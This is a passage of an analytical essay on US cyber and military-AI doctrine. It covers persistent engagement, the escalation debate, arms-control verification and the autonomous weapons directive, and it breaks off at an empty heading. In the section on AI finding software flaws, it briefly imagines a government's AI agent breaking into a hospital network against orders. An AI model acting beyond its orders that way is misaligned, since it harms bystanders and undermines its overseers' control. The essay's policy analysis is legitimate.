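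In July 2015 government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, also agreed on eleven voluntary norms in a UN report. Under these norms, states in peacetime should not damage infrastructure that provides essential services to another country's public, attack its computer emergency teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. The experts did not try to limit cyber weapons. Such limits are difficult because inspectors cannot count software, and defenders need the same knowledge of security flaws to fix them that attackers need to exploit them.

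The United States and China reached a separate understanding in September 2015. The Justice Department had charged five Chinese officers with stealing trade secrets in 2014, and officials were preparing sanctions before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its companies. FireEye, a security company, counted more than 60 intrusions a month by groups it linked to China in early 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. Much of that decline came before the agreement, so the criminal charges and a reorganisation of the Chinese military may explain it just as well as Xi's promise does. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the understanding.

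### Why Washington changed its mind

In June 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees. They took background-check files on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. The breach broke no agreed rule, because governments had accepted limits on commercial theft and damage to infrastructure but not on spying on one another. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said publicly that the United States would not have hesitated to do the same.

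The following year Russian military intelligence stole emails from Democratic Party officials and had them published during the presidential campaign, while a company in St Petersburg ran fake American accounts on social media. Obama's advisers considered a cyberattack in response but worried that Russia might then interfere with the vote itself. The government waited until December to expel 35 Russian officials and impose sanctions.

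Deterrence seemed to be working against the attacks planners feared most, since no state had shut down the American power grid. But a threat to retaliate deters only acts serious enough to justify carrying it out. If a government will use force only after a loss of, say, $10 billion, a rival can inflict a hundred losses of $1 billion each without facing retaliation.

Nuclear-style threats also work poorly in cyberspace. As an article in War on the Rocks explains, victims may take a long time to identify an attacker, and a government that demonstrates a cyber weapon may ruin it by prompting others to fix the flaw it exploits. Diplomacy had stalled too. In June 2017, a new group of UN experts failed to agree on how international law, including the right of self-defence, applies to cyberattacks.

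### Persistent engagement

In the spring of 2018 Cyber Command published *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*, which set out the doctrine now called persistent engagement. It sought superiority in the limited sense used in joint doctrine. In June the Joint Chiefs warned that even this limited superiority might be impractical in cyberspace.

The reasoning drew heavily on the scholars Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, who had argued in 2017 that deterrence was not a credible strategy for cyberspace. Networks connect everyone, so rivals are always in contact and there is no clear peacetime in which forces can stand ready and wait. Cyberspace also changes constantly, because users update software and replace machines.

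If defenders have a 5 per cent chance each month of finding and closing an intruder's secret way in, the chance that it still works after a year is 0.95 to the power of 12, or 54 per cent. A force that breaks in once and then waits for a war may find its access gone, so both it and its rival have to keep looking for new ways in.

The command therefore concluded that it should act first and keep acting. Its operators would "defend forward" by countering hackers as close as possible to where the hackers worked, on foreign servers and in the networks of countries under attack. This would let them learn what tools an opponent was using and warn potential victims. It would also force the opponent to spend time and money on defence, leaving less for attacks.

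Congress and President Trump removed legal obstacles to cyber operations the same year. In August Trump replaced Obama's directive with a classified one that let the defence secretary approve many operations without asking the president. Congress classed secret military cyber operations as a traditional military activity, which exempted them from the stricter rules for covert action. Cyber Command had become a full combatant command in May, with 133 teams.

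On the day of the November 2018 elections, Cyber Command cut off internet access for the St Petersburg company that had run the fake accounts. It also began sending teams to allied countries, at their invitation, to search networks for Russian and other intruders. One team worked in Ukraine in the months before the 2022 invasion. These searches alarm rivals less than other forms of defending forward, because the teams work on networks whose owners have asked for help.

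### The dispute over escalation

The critics' case rests on the security dilemma. An American team inside a Russian network may be there to spot the next attack on the United States or to prepare to shut down Russian power stations, and Russian defenders who find it cannot tell which. Jason Healey, a cyber strategist at Columbia University and a former White House official, warned in 2019 that the doctrine might increase attacks. Its supporters expected American pressure to calm opponents, but if opponents took it for aggression they would respond with more attacks, which Cyber Command would take as a reason to press harder. An essay in Lawfare argued that the main powers all regard cyber offence as a vital tool, and that this leads to escalation instead of a stable defensive balance.

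Harknett, who had spent a year as a scholar-in-residence at Cyber Command, defended its vision, also in Lawfare, as a response to fundamental changes in cyberspace since the command's founding. He and Fischerkeller expected competitors who met every day to learn which acts others would tolerate, a result they called "agreed competition". Armies have often recognised unwritten limits, and Schelling and Halperin had argued that arms control does not need a treaty. But tacit limits are easiest to see when both sides can observe each other's behaviour, and cyber operators try hard to hide theirs.

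### What the evidence shows

The broadest evidence comes from records of past incidents. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, two political scientists, searched public reports for cyber incidents between pairs of states with a history of disputes. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), they found that only 20 of 126 active rival pairs had clashed in cyberspace between 2001 and 2011, and that most incidents did little damage. *Cyber Strategy* (2018), which they wrote with Benjamin Jensen, extended the record to 192 incidents from 2000 to 2014. The target made a concession in 11 of them, about 6 per cent.

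These figures suggest that cyber operations seldom start wars or force a rival to concede. But the dataset contains only incidents that became public, and successful intrusions are the most likely to stay hidden. It also ends well before 2018, so it cannot show the effects of persistent engagement. The record gives little support to either side of the dispute, because rivals were showing restraint before the doctrine that was supposed to produce it.

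Surveys suggest that one reason for the restraint is that people judge an attack by the kind of weapon as well as by the damage. *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, compared how Americans responded to hypothetical cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks on their country that had the same effects. Respondents were much less willing to use military force in response to a cyberattack than to a conventional or nuclear attack. Kreps and Schneider called this distinction between kinds of weapon a firebreak.

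The firebreak has limits. Kreps and Das found in *Warring from the virtual to the real* that support for retaliatory airstrikes was much higher when a cyberattack had killed Americans than when it had caused only economic losses. Agreement between the political parties on who was responsible raised support by less, but across a wider range of responses.

*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes a separate experiment in which 800 online respondents chose to limit escalation about 43 per cent of the time. All of these surveys recorded what members of the public said they would want, whereas a president in a real crisis has to consider secret intelligence, advisers and domestic rivals.

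Lonergan and Lonergan (2023), in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, argue that the nature of cyber operations limits escalation. Cyberattacks that do serious damage take months of preparation against a specific target. Their effects are uncertain and usually limited, and both attacker and victim can keep quiet about them. A leader who wants to escalate quickly therefore often finds that the right tool is not ready, and a victim who wants to avoid a fight can ignore the attack. Their case studies of American rivalries support this argument. They make a narrow exception for operations that touch nuclear command systems. Because they studied crises that stopped short of a major war, their cases can show how states avoided escalation but provide less evidence about how often states might fail to do so.

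A crisis in June 2019 illustrates their argument. Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Trump approved airstrikes and then called them off. Cyber Command instead attacked a database that Iran used to plan attacks on oil tankers. Iran did not respond with force to the cyberattack, and the crisis passed. But in September, drones and missiles that Washington attributed to Iran hit Saudi Arabia's largest oil-processing plant.

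### When cyber operations add to the pressure

Healey and Jervis (2020) tried to reconcile the two camps in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*. Jervis had analysed the security dilemma four decades earlier. They thought it more useful to ask when cyber operations are escalatory than whether they are, and identified four mechanisms.

In relatively calm times, cyber operations can act as a "pressure release" by giving a government a less dangerous option than bombing, as in June 2019. A cyber contest can also push states towards armed conflict, through the mechanisms called "spark" and "pull out the big guns". The "escalation inversion" happens in an acute crisis, when the features that made cyber operations safe start to make them dangerous. Secrecy makes it hard to tell spying from preparation for an attack. A state that may lose its access to an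 enemy network tomorrow has a reason to use it today, which is Schelling's problem of the vulnerable bomber on an airfield. A general who expects war anyway may want to disable the enemy's communications first.

Healey and Jervis argued from theory and history, and nobody has observed an acute crisis between two major powers in which both used cyber weapons heavily. In a summary for the Atlantic Council, they accepted that cyber conflict had not yet caused a traditional armed attack, partly because governments recognised tacit upper limits. Defenders of persistent engagement can cite this in their favour. Healey and Jervis also gave critics some support by adding that this restraint might not last, because the conflict was intensifying.

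The best experimental evidence on an acute crisis comes from *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which 580 wargame players worked in teams as a national cabinet facing a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber tool that could disable the rival's nuclear command system, and whether the team's own system had a weakness.

Fear of being hacked did not make teams in the wargame rush to launch nuclear weapons, contrary to what Schelling's reasoning might suggest. Confidence was the greater danger, because teams with a cyber tool were more inclined to attack the rival's nuclear forces. Some teams that knew of a weakness in their own system also wanted to automate launches or delegate launch authority to subordinates, which raises the risk of accidental war. A wargame cannot reproduce the fear of a real nuclear crisis, but the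 finding about cyber tools matters for doctrine because persistent engagement rewards operators for gaining access to a rival's systems.

### Did the intrusions stop?

The predicted escalation to war did not happen after 2018, but the intrusions continued. In December 2020 a private security company discovered an operation that Cyber Command had not anticipated. Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update for network software made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers downloaded the update, and the hackers then broke into at least nine federal agencies.

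A Chinese campaign that analysts call Volt Typhoon is even harder to reconcile with the doctrine's promise. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had kept access to some American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years. The hackers therefore had access for nearly the whole period of persistent engagement. The agencies judged that Beijing wanted to be able to disrupt those services in a crisis. The 2015 norms forbid damaging such infrastructure but do not clearly forbid preparing to damage it.

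Defenders of the doctrine reply that there would have been more intrusions without it. They may be right, but most of the evidence is secret and no comparable country chose otherwise. The clearer effects are local. The 2018 operation took one Russian company offline for a few days, and searches of allied networks have exposed malicious software that companies could then block.

### Superiority again in 2026

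*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, published by the White House in March 2026, commits the government to defeating attackers "before they breach our networks and systems" and to using offensive and defensive operations together. One of its six pillars is to "sustain superiority" in critical and emerging technologies. The word "stability" occurs once, in a sentence about AI diplomacy.

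Analysts disagree about how new the 2026 strategy is. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that each pillar mirrors earlier policy, whereas *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, called the emphasis on pre-emptive disruption a major departure. The Congressional Research Service is closer to right about government operations, because Cyber Command had been defending forward for eight years under presidents of both parties. But Trump's 2018 strategy both threatened consequences and promoted responsible behaviour among states, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Is Strengthening America's Cybersecurity*, and the 2026 text has much less on responsible behaviour.

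In its 2026 strategy, the government warned that it would not "confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm". The warning may deter attackers who believe it, but it is also a threat to cross the escalation firebreak that Kreps and Schneider found, which has probably helped to keep cyber conflicts small.

The other part is a promise to "unleash" private companies to disrupt adversary networks. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* pointed out that private companies cannot legally hack back. In August 2026 the administration began letting vetted companies carry out government-approved operations against foreign criminal groups, according to Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026). Criminals in some countries work with the security services, so a company could attack a foreign government without meaning to.

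Commanders now want cyber operations as a routine part of conventional campaigns. In August, Hegseth announced the largest overhaul of Cyber Command since its founding and tied victory in every domain to cyber superiority, according to *Hegseth's Cybercom 2.0* (2026). Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior cyber policy official, said in September that requests for cyber operations far exceed what the force can supply (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*).

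How much these operations contribute is uncertain. Trump attributed power cuts during the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to a cyberattack, but experts told CyberScoop that the physical attacks alone could explain them. *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, expressed doubt that Cyber Command could support a war and run more disruption campaigns at the same time.

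### The UN's permanent forum

While American doctrine was moving away from the norms of 2015, diplomats were trying to preserve them. A UN working group open to all member states met from 2021 to 2025 and finally agreed to create a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which held its first full session from 20 to 24 July 2026. It inherited the eleven norms and a directory of official contacts whom governments can call during a cyber incident. The directory is a confidence-building measure much like the hotline of 1963, though it serves many governments instead of two.

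EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes an institution with little power. It meets every year and reviews its working methods every fifth year, but all its decisions need consensus, so any government can block one. Some states still want to implement the existing voluntary norms, while others, prominently Russia, want a binding treaty. Member states also blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, without having to give a reason. Many of those organisations run or defend the networks under discussion.

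Defenders of the UN forum can point to a better record than most recent arms control. UN experts and working groups reached consensus in 2010, 2013, 2015, 2021 and 2025, a period when Russia invaded Ukraine and the nuclear treaties lapsed. Agreement has been easy partly because the norms are voluntary and vague. The forum is more likely to help states explain incidents than to reduce their number, but such explanations are useful in a crisis.

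### AI that finds software flaws

AI systems can now find and exploit flaws in software, and militaries are adopting them quickly. Attackers used AI in recent intrusions into American and Canadian systems, and NATO's defenders use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026, *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says*). Cyber Command's budget request for one AI programme rose from $5 million for 2026 to $138 million for 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). The US Army's cyber command has designed an entire network protection team of AI agents (*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026).

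This weakens one of the main reasons for expecting cyber conflict to stay limited. Lonergan and Lonergan's argument depends on serious attacks being slow to prepare, and the shortage of supply that Sutton describes has the same cause. If AI shortens the preparation, leaders in a crisis will have more options ready, and smaller states and criminal groups will be able to attempt operations that once needed a large agency.

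Defenders can also use these tools to find and repair flaws in their own code before anyone attacks. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more will depend largely on how quickly owners install repairs. A software company may fix a flaw in days, but a small water utility may take months to install the fix, which gives an attacker time to use AI to work out the flaw from the published repair.

Better defence can also make a crisis more dangerous. If AI raised the monthly chance of discovering an intruder from 5 to 20 per cent, the chance that a way in still worked after a year would fall from 54 to 7 per cent. That would help the defender in peacetime, but a government that held such access when a crisis began would have a stronger reason to use it at once, a sharper form of the escalation inversion.

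This change is less of a problem for the surveys, because they measured how people feel about cyberattacks as a class of weapon. If Americans are reluctant to bomb a country over a cyberattack, they may stay reluctant when AI carries out the attack. Kreps and Das's result on casualties suggests that the reluctance would fade if more capable attacks began to kill people.

Tacit limits face a different problem because they depend on each side being able to read the other's actions as deliberate. EU Cyber Direct notes that AI's autonomy strains norms written for human conduct. If a government's AI agent breaks into a hospital network against orders, the government will have to persuade the victim that this was an accident, and the victim will have heard other governments make the same claim falsely.

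## What moved the three doctrines: a comparison of the causes

Governments failed to limit bombers in the 1930s, accepted nuclear parity and agreed to protect satellites around 1970, and have repeatedly changed course on space and cyberspace since 2001. Historians and strategists offer seven main explanations for such changes. A country may lose a monopoly or a clear lead, both sides may become vulnerable, or a shocking event may frighten them. Both sides may find a way to verify limits, or come to believe that attack or defence has the advantage. A new service or command may want a larger role, or a new government may take office.

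In the table, "yes" means that a cause was present, not that it pushed a government in any particular direction.

| Episode and outcome | Lost monopoly or clear lead | Shared vulnerability | Recent shock | Checkable limits | Belief that attack has the advantage | New service or command with a stake | New government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers, 1932–34: limits failed | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
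| Nuclear parity, 1964–72: stability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Against cities, but not against hidden forces | Yes | No |
| Space, 1967–72: stability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Space, 2001–06: superiority | No | Mostly American | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Space, 2010: stability | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Space, 2018 onward: superiority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for tests that leave debris | Yes | Yes | Partly |
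| Cyber, 2011–15: stability | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Cyber, 2018: superiority | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some entries are judgement calls. The shock in the first row is Japan's bombing of Shanghai, which began days before the Geneva conference opened. The 2001–06 row has no shock because nobody had attacked a satellite, and the Rumsfeld commission reported eight months before the attacks of 11 September. Nixon's taking office in 1969 does not count as a cause because he continued a policy that Johnson's officials had already set.

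### Shared danger and slow learning

Shared vulnerability and a recent shock were present in all four turns to stability. They were also present at Geneva and in both turns to superiority in 2018, so they cannot be enough on their own to cause a turn to stability. A government that knows it is vulnerable can seek an agreement or try to escape the vulnerability.

The kind of shock may matter more. Doctrine turned toward stability after the Cuban missile crisis, the Starfish Prime test and the debris from China's 2007 test, which endangered everyone. It turned toward superiority after events that exposed American weaknesses, namely China's high-altitude launch in 2013, the theft of American personnel files and Russia's interference in the 2016 election. This pattern is easy to find in hindsight, and it fits the 2011–15 cyber row badly, because the worm of 2008 had harmed only the United States.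 In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger also doubts that the Cold War's false alarms made governments much more willing to negotiate. After American warning computers showed a false Soviet attack in 1979, the superpowers signed no new limits on nuclear weapons until 1987.

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, thought that governments change course by learning. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), he compared five areas, including the destructive power of nuclear weapons, their control and their spread to other countries, and found different degrees of learning in each. The two superpowers often reached the same conclusion separately, long before they cooperated. Nikita Khrushchev, for example, recalled that he could not sleep for several days after learning the facts about nuclear weapons, until he became convinced that nobody could ever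 use them. American and Soviet leaders did not jointly declare until 1985 that a nuclear war could not be won.

Nye (2011), in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, applied this history to computer networks. The superpowers had taken more than two decades to negotiate limits on their forces, and the World Wide Web was then about two decades old, so he asked whether cyberspace was approaching a similar point. He suggested that governments start by cooperating against criminals and terrorists, whom they all had reason to stop, and thought that repeated tit-for-tat might eventually produce some rules on spying.

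Part of this came true. In 2015 the UN experts agreed on their norms, and China promised to stop stealing trade secrets after American criminal charges and the threat of sanctions. But within three years Washington had adopted persistent engagement, whose supporters also said they had learned from experience. Nye's account is therefore better at explaining why doctrine changes slowly than at predicting which way it will go. Nye later warned in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that comparisons with nuclear deterrence mislead, because states do not expect to prevent every cyberattack.

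### Why inspection is so hard to accept

An arms race costs both sides money that they could save by agreeing to stop. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that they seldom agree because inspections have to reveal enough to expose a violation, but not so much that the inspecting country learns how to win a war. The usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat, is incomplete in their view because inspectors with enough access could catch any cheating.

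They set this out in a formal model, which a simplified example can illustrate. Suppose a country that secretly breaks a deal has a 10 per cent chance each year of finishing a new weapon. The weapon would be worth 50 to it and the attempt costs 1 a year, so cheating gains it 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 on average. Keeping the deal is worth 10, which the country loses if it finishes the weapon, because everyone then knows, or if the other side detects the work first. If the yearly chance of detection is d, the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9d), which exceeds the gain of 4 when d is above one third. If the weapon were worth 100, d would have to exceed about 89 per cent.

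Spies and satellites alone may provide that chance of detection. If they do not, the deal needs inspectors, and the more access the inspectors have, the more their country could gain by breaking the deal and attacking. No deal is possible when deterring cheating requires more access than a country can safely allow. If inspectors learned only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

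Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that both concealed weapons work and guarded him. He had reason to fear the inspectors because the CIA had penetrated earlier teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

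The theory also explains much of what happened between the world wars. Warships took years to build in open yards, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft did need them, and British cabinet papers from 1932 and 1933 show that Britain had a private reason to oppose inspection. Inspectors would have discovered that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which the minister for the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to help defend it.

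Coe and Vaynman go too far when they conclude that British resistance wrecked the disarmament talks, because London had accepted a trial of inspections before Germany walked out. Germany's exit is better evidence for sceptics of arms control. An August 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, which cites the strategist Colin Gray's *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that hostile governments will not limit the weapons they most need. It adds that Washington often overlooks violations to keep an agreement alive. Hitler's Germany fits this argument. The Soviet Union fits it less well, because it was also hostile but in 1972 accepted limits on missile launchers and missile defences, though not on warheads.

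### Technologies that are easier to limit

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why limits on some technologies are easier to check than limits on others. They scored 24 weapon technologies on two properties, splitting some into periods because the scores changed. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian versions. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. This matters because an inspector examining a widely used technology also sees a great deal else.

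Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is not widely used. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so governments need inspectors, but inspectors in an enrichment plant learn little about an army. Warships are widely used but easy to recognise, so foreign intelligence can watch them. Five technologies are both widely used and hard to tell apart, the worst combination, which Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since the 1950s and space technology since about 1970. Of these, only biotechnology has a treaty, and that treaty has serious verification problems.

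Their account of space matches the table fairly well. In the 1960s satellites did a few distinct jobs, and an American report in 1966 concluded that the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide a programme to put bombs in orbit. The 1967 treaty could therefore do without inspectors. In the 1970s spacecraft that could dock with satellites made civilian and military uses harder to tell apart. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban on them, and that inspections might disclose too much. As far as the record shows, the argument was sincere, but it also suited a government that wanted to build missile defences in orbit.

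The theory fits early aircraft less well. Vaynman and Volpe class aircraft as easy to distinguish, which is fair for the combat jets that a 1990 treaty limited in Europe. But the delegates at Geneva worried about converted airliners, and they had good reason to.

The two studies, which share an author, also differ on the missile limits of 1972. Washington had proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964 without success. Coe and Vaynman attribute the 1972 limits to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the missiles had changed too. In 1962 Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, but by 1971 the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had become larger. Both explanations may be true, but better satellites can help governments check limits on many kinds of weapon, whereas silos made only missiles easier to identify.

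Governments can sometimes design inspections that check compliance without revealing military secrets. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to check a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. Their later proposal gave inspectors access to a single missile plant, where a sensor could detect a banned missile leaving without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

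In the table, checkable limits were missing when the bomber talks failed, but they were also missing during the turns to stability in 2010 and 2011–15. Those turns relied on voluntary norms and American self-restraint and lasted only a few years, while the 1972 treaty on missile defence lasted thirty years. Verification therefore seems to help restraint last more than it helps start it. It does not guarantee that a government will stay in a treaty, since the United States left the missile defence treaty for reasons that had little to do with cheating.

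### Services, rivals and presidents

The belief that attack has the advantage was present in every case, so it cannot explain why doctrine changed. Nye wrote that offence dominated in cyberspace in the same year that the Pentagon published a fairly cautious cyber strategy. Nuclear parity is a partial exception. Nothing could protect cities, but the American and Soviet governments each came to expect that enough of their missiles would survive an attack, and the limits set under parity lasted longest. One case is weak evidence, though it fits what Schelling and Jervis would have predicted.

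In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen tested two broader theories about doctrine on Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. According to organisation theory, armed forces want money, independence and predictability, and they tend to favour offensive doctrines because an attacker chooses the time and place. They value predictability highly, according to a Niskanen Center summary of Posen's argument, because they have few chances to practise realistically for destroying another organisation like themselves. According to balance-of-power theory, a growing foreign threat makes political leaders intervene and change doctrine. Posen found this second theory more useful. In Britain, for example, RAF leaders had long preferred bombers, but ministers pressed for fighters as Germany rearmed.

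The later cases give each theory some support. McNamara overruled the Air Force when it asked for several thousand missiles, and Obama kept the decision on major cyberattacks for himself a few years after the military founded Cyber Command. In both cases a military organisation had a stake in superiority and civilians restrained it. But civilians can also push for superiority, as Rumsfeld's commission did. Balance-of-power theory does not easily explain the same period, because the United States adopted a more aggressive space doctrine when no rival was close to catching up, and a more restrained one after China destroyed a satellite.

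New services do not always come before a turn to superiority. The United States closed its original Space Command in 2002, during its first turn to superiority in space, and founded the Space Force in December 2019, a year and a half after Trump had called for dominance there. Cyberspace is the best evidence that service interests shape doctrine, since Cyber Command wrote the 2018 doctrine itself.

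Services can nonetheless keep a doctrine after the evidence has turned against it. In *Airpower and the Cult of the Offensive*, Carter (1998), then a US Air Force major, studied the RAF from 1918 to 1938, the Israeli Air Force from 1967 to 1973 and the US Air Force from 1953 to 1965. He concluded that faith in attack had at times become so strong that air forces stopped judging their doctrine objectively. All three had offensive doctrines when his cases began, so his study cannot show how common the problem is.

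A new government played no part in the two changes in American doctrine during the Cold War, but played at least some part in all five since 2001. This may be because the Cold War agreements were formal and backed by Congress, while most later policies were documents that the next president could replace.

Political change can also make agreement easier. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a study of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, Vaynman argues that upheaval in a rival country makes other states less sure of what it wants. States that had expected it to cheat then find a deal with intrusive inspections worth trying, while states that had trusted it may want a formal agreement with some light reporting. In 1987 American officials were unsure whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, while Soviet advisers were studying Reagan's political troubles, and the missile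 treaty followed that December. Hitler's appointment in 1933 made agreement harder, though Vaynman could reply that it made Germany's intentions clearer.

### How far to trust the comparison

The seven causes can each be present or absent, which makes 128 possible combinations, but the table has only eight rows. No statistical method could separate the causes with so little evidence. Seven of the eight rows also follow American policy, so they may be better evidence about the United States than about states in general.

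The rows are not independent. The nuclear and satellite agreements of 1972 were parts of one bargain, one administration made the policy changes of 2010 and 2011–15, and another made those of 2018. There were probably closer to five separate decisions than eight. Each entry also relies on hindsight, because anyone who knows that a policy changed in 2010 can usually find a shock a few years earlier.

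The comparison leaves out the most common kind of year, when nobody tried to limit anything. By Vaynman's count, arms control agreements have been only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. The labels "stability" and "superiority" also exaggerate how much the doctrines changed. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Washington has always tried to stay ahead in nuclear weapons and has supported treaties that would lock in an American advantage.

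### Which causes are visible for AI

Three of the seven causes are fairly easy to observe for AI. The next American president takes office in January 2029. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would have an obvious interest in asking for more autonomous weapons. Governments also publish strategies that show whether they believe AI favours attack or defence, although those beliefs may be wrong.

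It is harder to judge whether a country has lost its lead in military AI than whether it has lost a nuclear monopoly. In 1949 American aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the first Soviet atomic test, which showed that the American monopoly was over. Outsiders can test the AI models that companies release, but not the versions that armed forces have adapted using secret data, and they cannot observe how well soldiers use them.

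Shared vulnerability is even harder to judge with military AI. By 1972 each superpower could estimate how many of the other's missiles would survive an attack. Armed forces do not publish how much they depend on AI or how badly they would perform if an enemy deceived it, and they may not know themselves. A government could therefore wrongly believe that it was ahead and safe, and see no reason for restraint.

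Nobody can observe a shock before it happens, and a government might hide a failure of its own military AI. If the earlier pattern holds, governments would be more likely to accept limits after an accident that endangered both sides, and more likely to seek superiority after a rival's sudden success.

Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about verification. They expect military and civilian AI to look alike, with any sign of the intended use hidden in the code, and expect armed forces and companies to use AI so widely that no government will let inspectors examine it. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". This goes somewhat beyond their evidence. Their data set covers only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and excludes technologies that merely improve weapons, such as electricity and stealth. AI is mostly such a technology. They note that including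 these technologies would have made their theory look stronger, because no agreements limit them, but also that governments have had little to gain from limiting them.

The physical inputs to AI may be easier to monitor than the software. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a ban on producing the explosive material for nuclear weapons is easier to check than a ban on assembling the bomb, because only production needs large plants. Training the largest AI models also needs large, conspicuous buildings full of specialised chips. But an inspector who counted the chips would not know what the models were for, and a finished model can run on far fewer chips.

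Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit how armed forces use AI rather than what AI they own. The American promise on anti-satellite tests and the cyber norms of 2015 both limit use. Other countries can often see an attack or a test even when they cannot inspect the software behind it, but they can respond only after the damage is done.

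## United States military AI strategy, 2014 to December 2026

The United States began pursuing military AI to strengthen deterrence, and for about a decade officials set limits on its use while planning how to gain an advantage. In January 2026 the Pentagon made dominance its stated aim. President Trump has since replaced some of the older limits, and a revision of the most important one, the directive on autonomous weapons, appears to be three months overdue.

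### Offsets, Maven and the first principles

In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, President Obama's defence secretary, announced a search for technologies that would restore America's military edge. His deputy, Robert Work, ran the effort, which became known as the Third Offset. The United States had twice used technology to offset the Soviet army's larger numbers, with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with stealth aircraft and precise conventional weapons from the 1970s. By 2014 China and Russia had precise missiles of their own, and Work expected AI and autonomous machines to supply the next advantage. He argued that this advantage would strengthen conventional deterrence and so make war less likely.

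Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work started Project Maven in April 2017. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so Maven's team trained software to pick out vehicles and people. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to their company's part in the project, and Google let its contract lapse. Other companies continued the work, including Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System. The system combines data from many sensors and helps commanders choose targets. A Defense One headline in September 2026 called Maven the Pentagon's future "everything app".

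The Pentagon wrote its first AI strategy in 2018 and published a summary in February 2019. In it, officials warned that forces without AI would become irrelevant, but promised to lead in military ethics and AI safety and to share their safety procedures with other countries. In February 2020 the department adopted five principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" is the most concrete, because it means people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

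Pressure to move faster was already growing under President Biden. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within two years to counter China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. By most accounts it had delivered hundreds by the deadline.

### What the autonomous weapons directive requires

The Pentagon issued its main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, before the Third Offset, and last revised it in January 2023, according to a primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

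The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human to approve every shot, though people often describe it in those ways. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate varies with the weapon. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. Some weapons are exempt, such as guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need, as Breaking Defense noted.

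The 2023 revision added the five principles and a senior oversight group. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented it, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change".

Of all the American rules on military AI, the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) comes closest to addressing stability. One of its stated purposes is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. A drone that fires on the wrong ship during a crisis could start a fight that neither government chose.

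### Memorandum 25 and its limits

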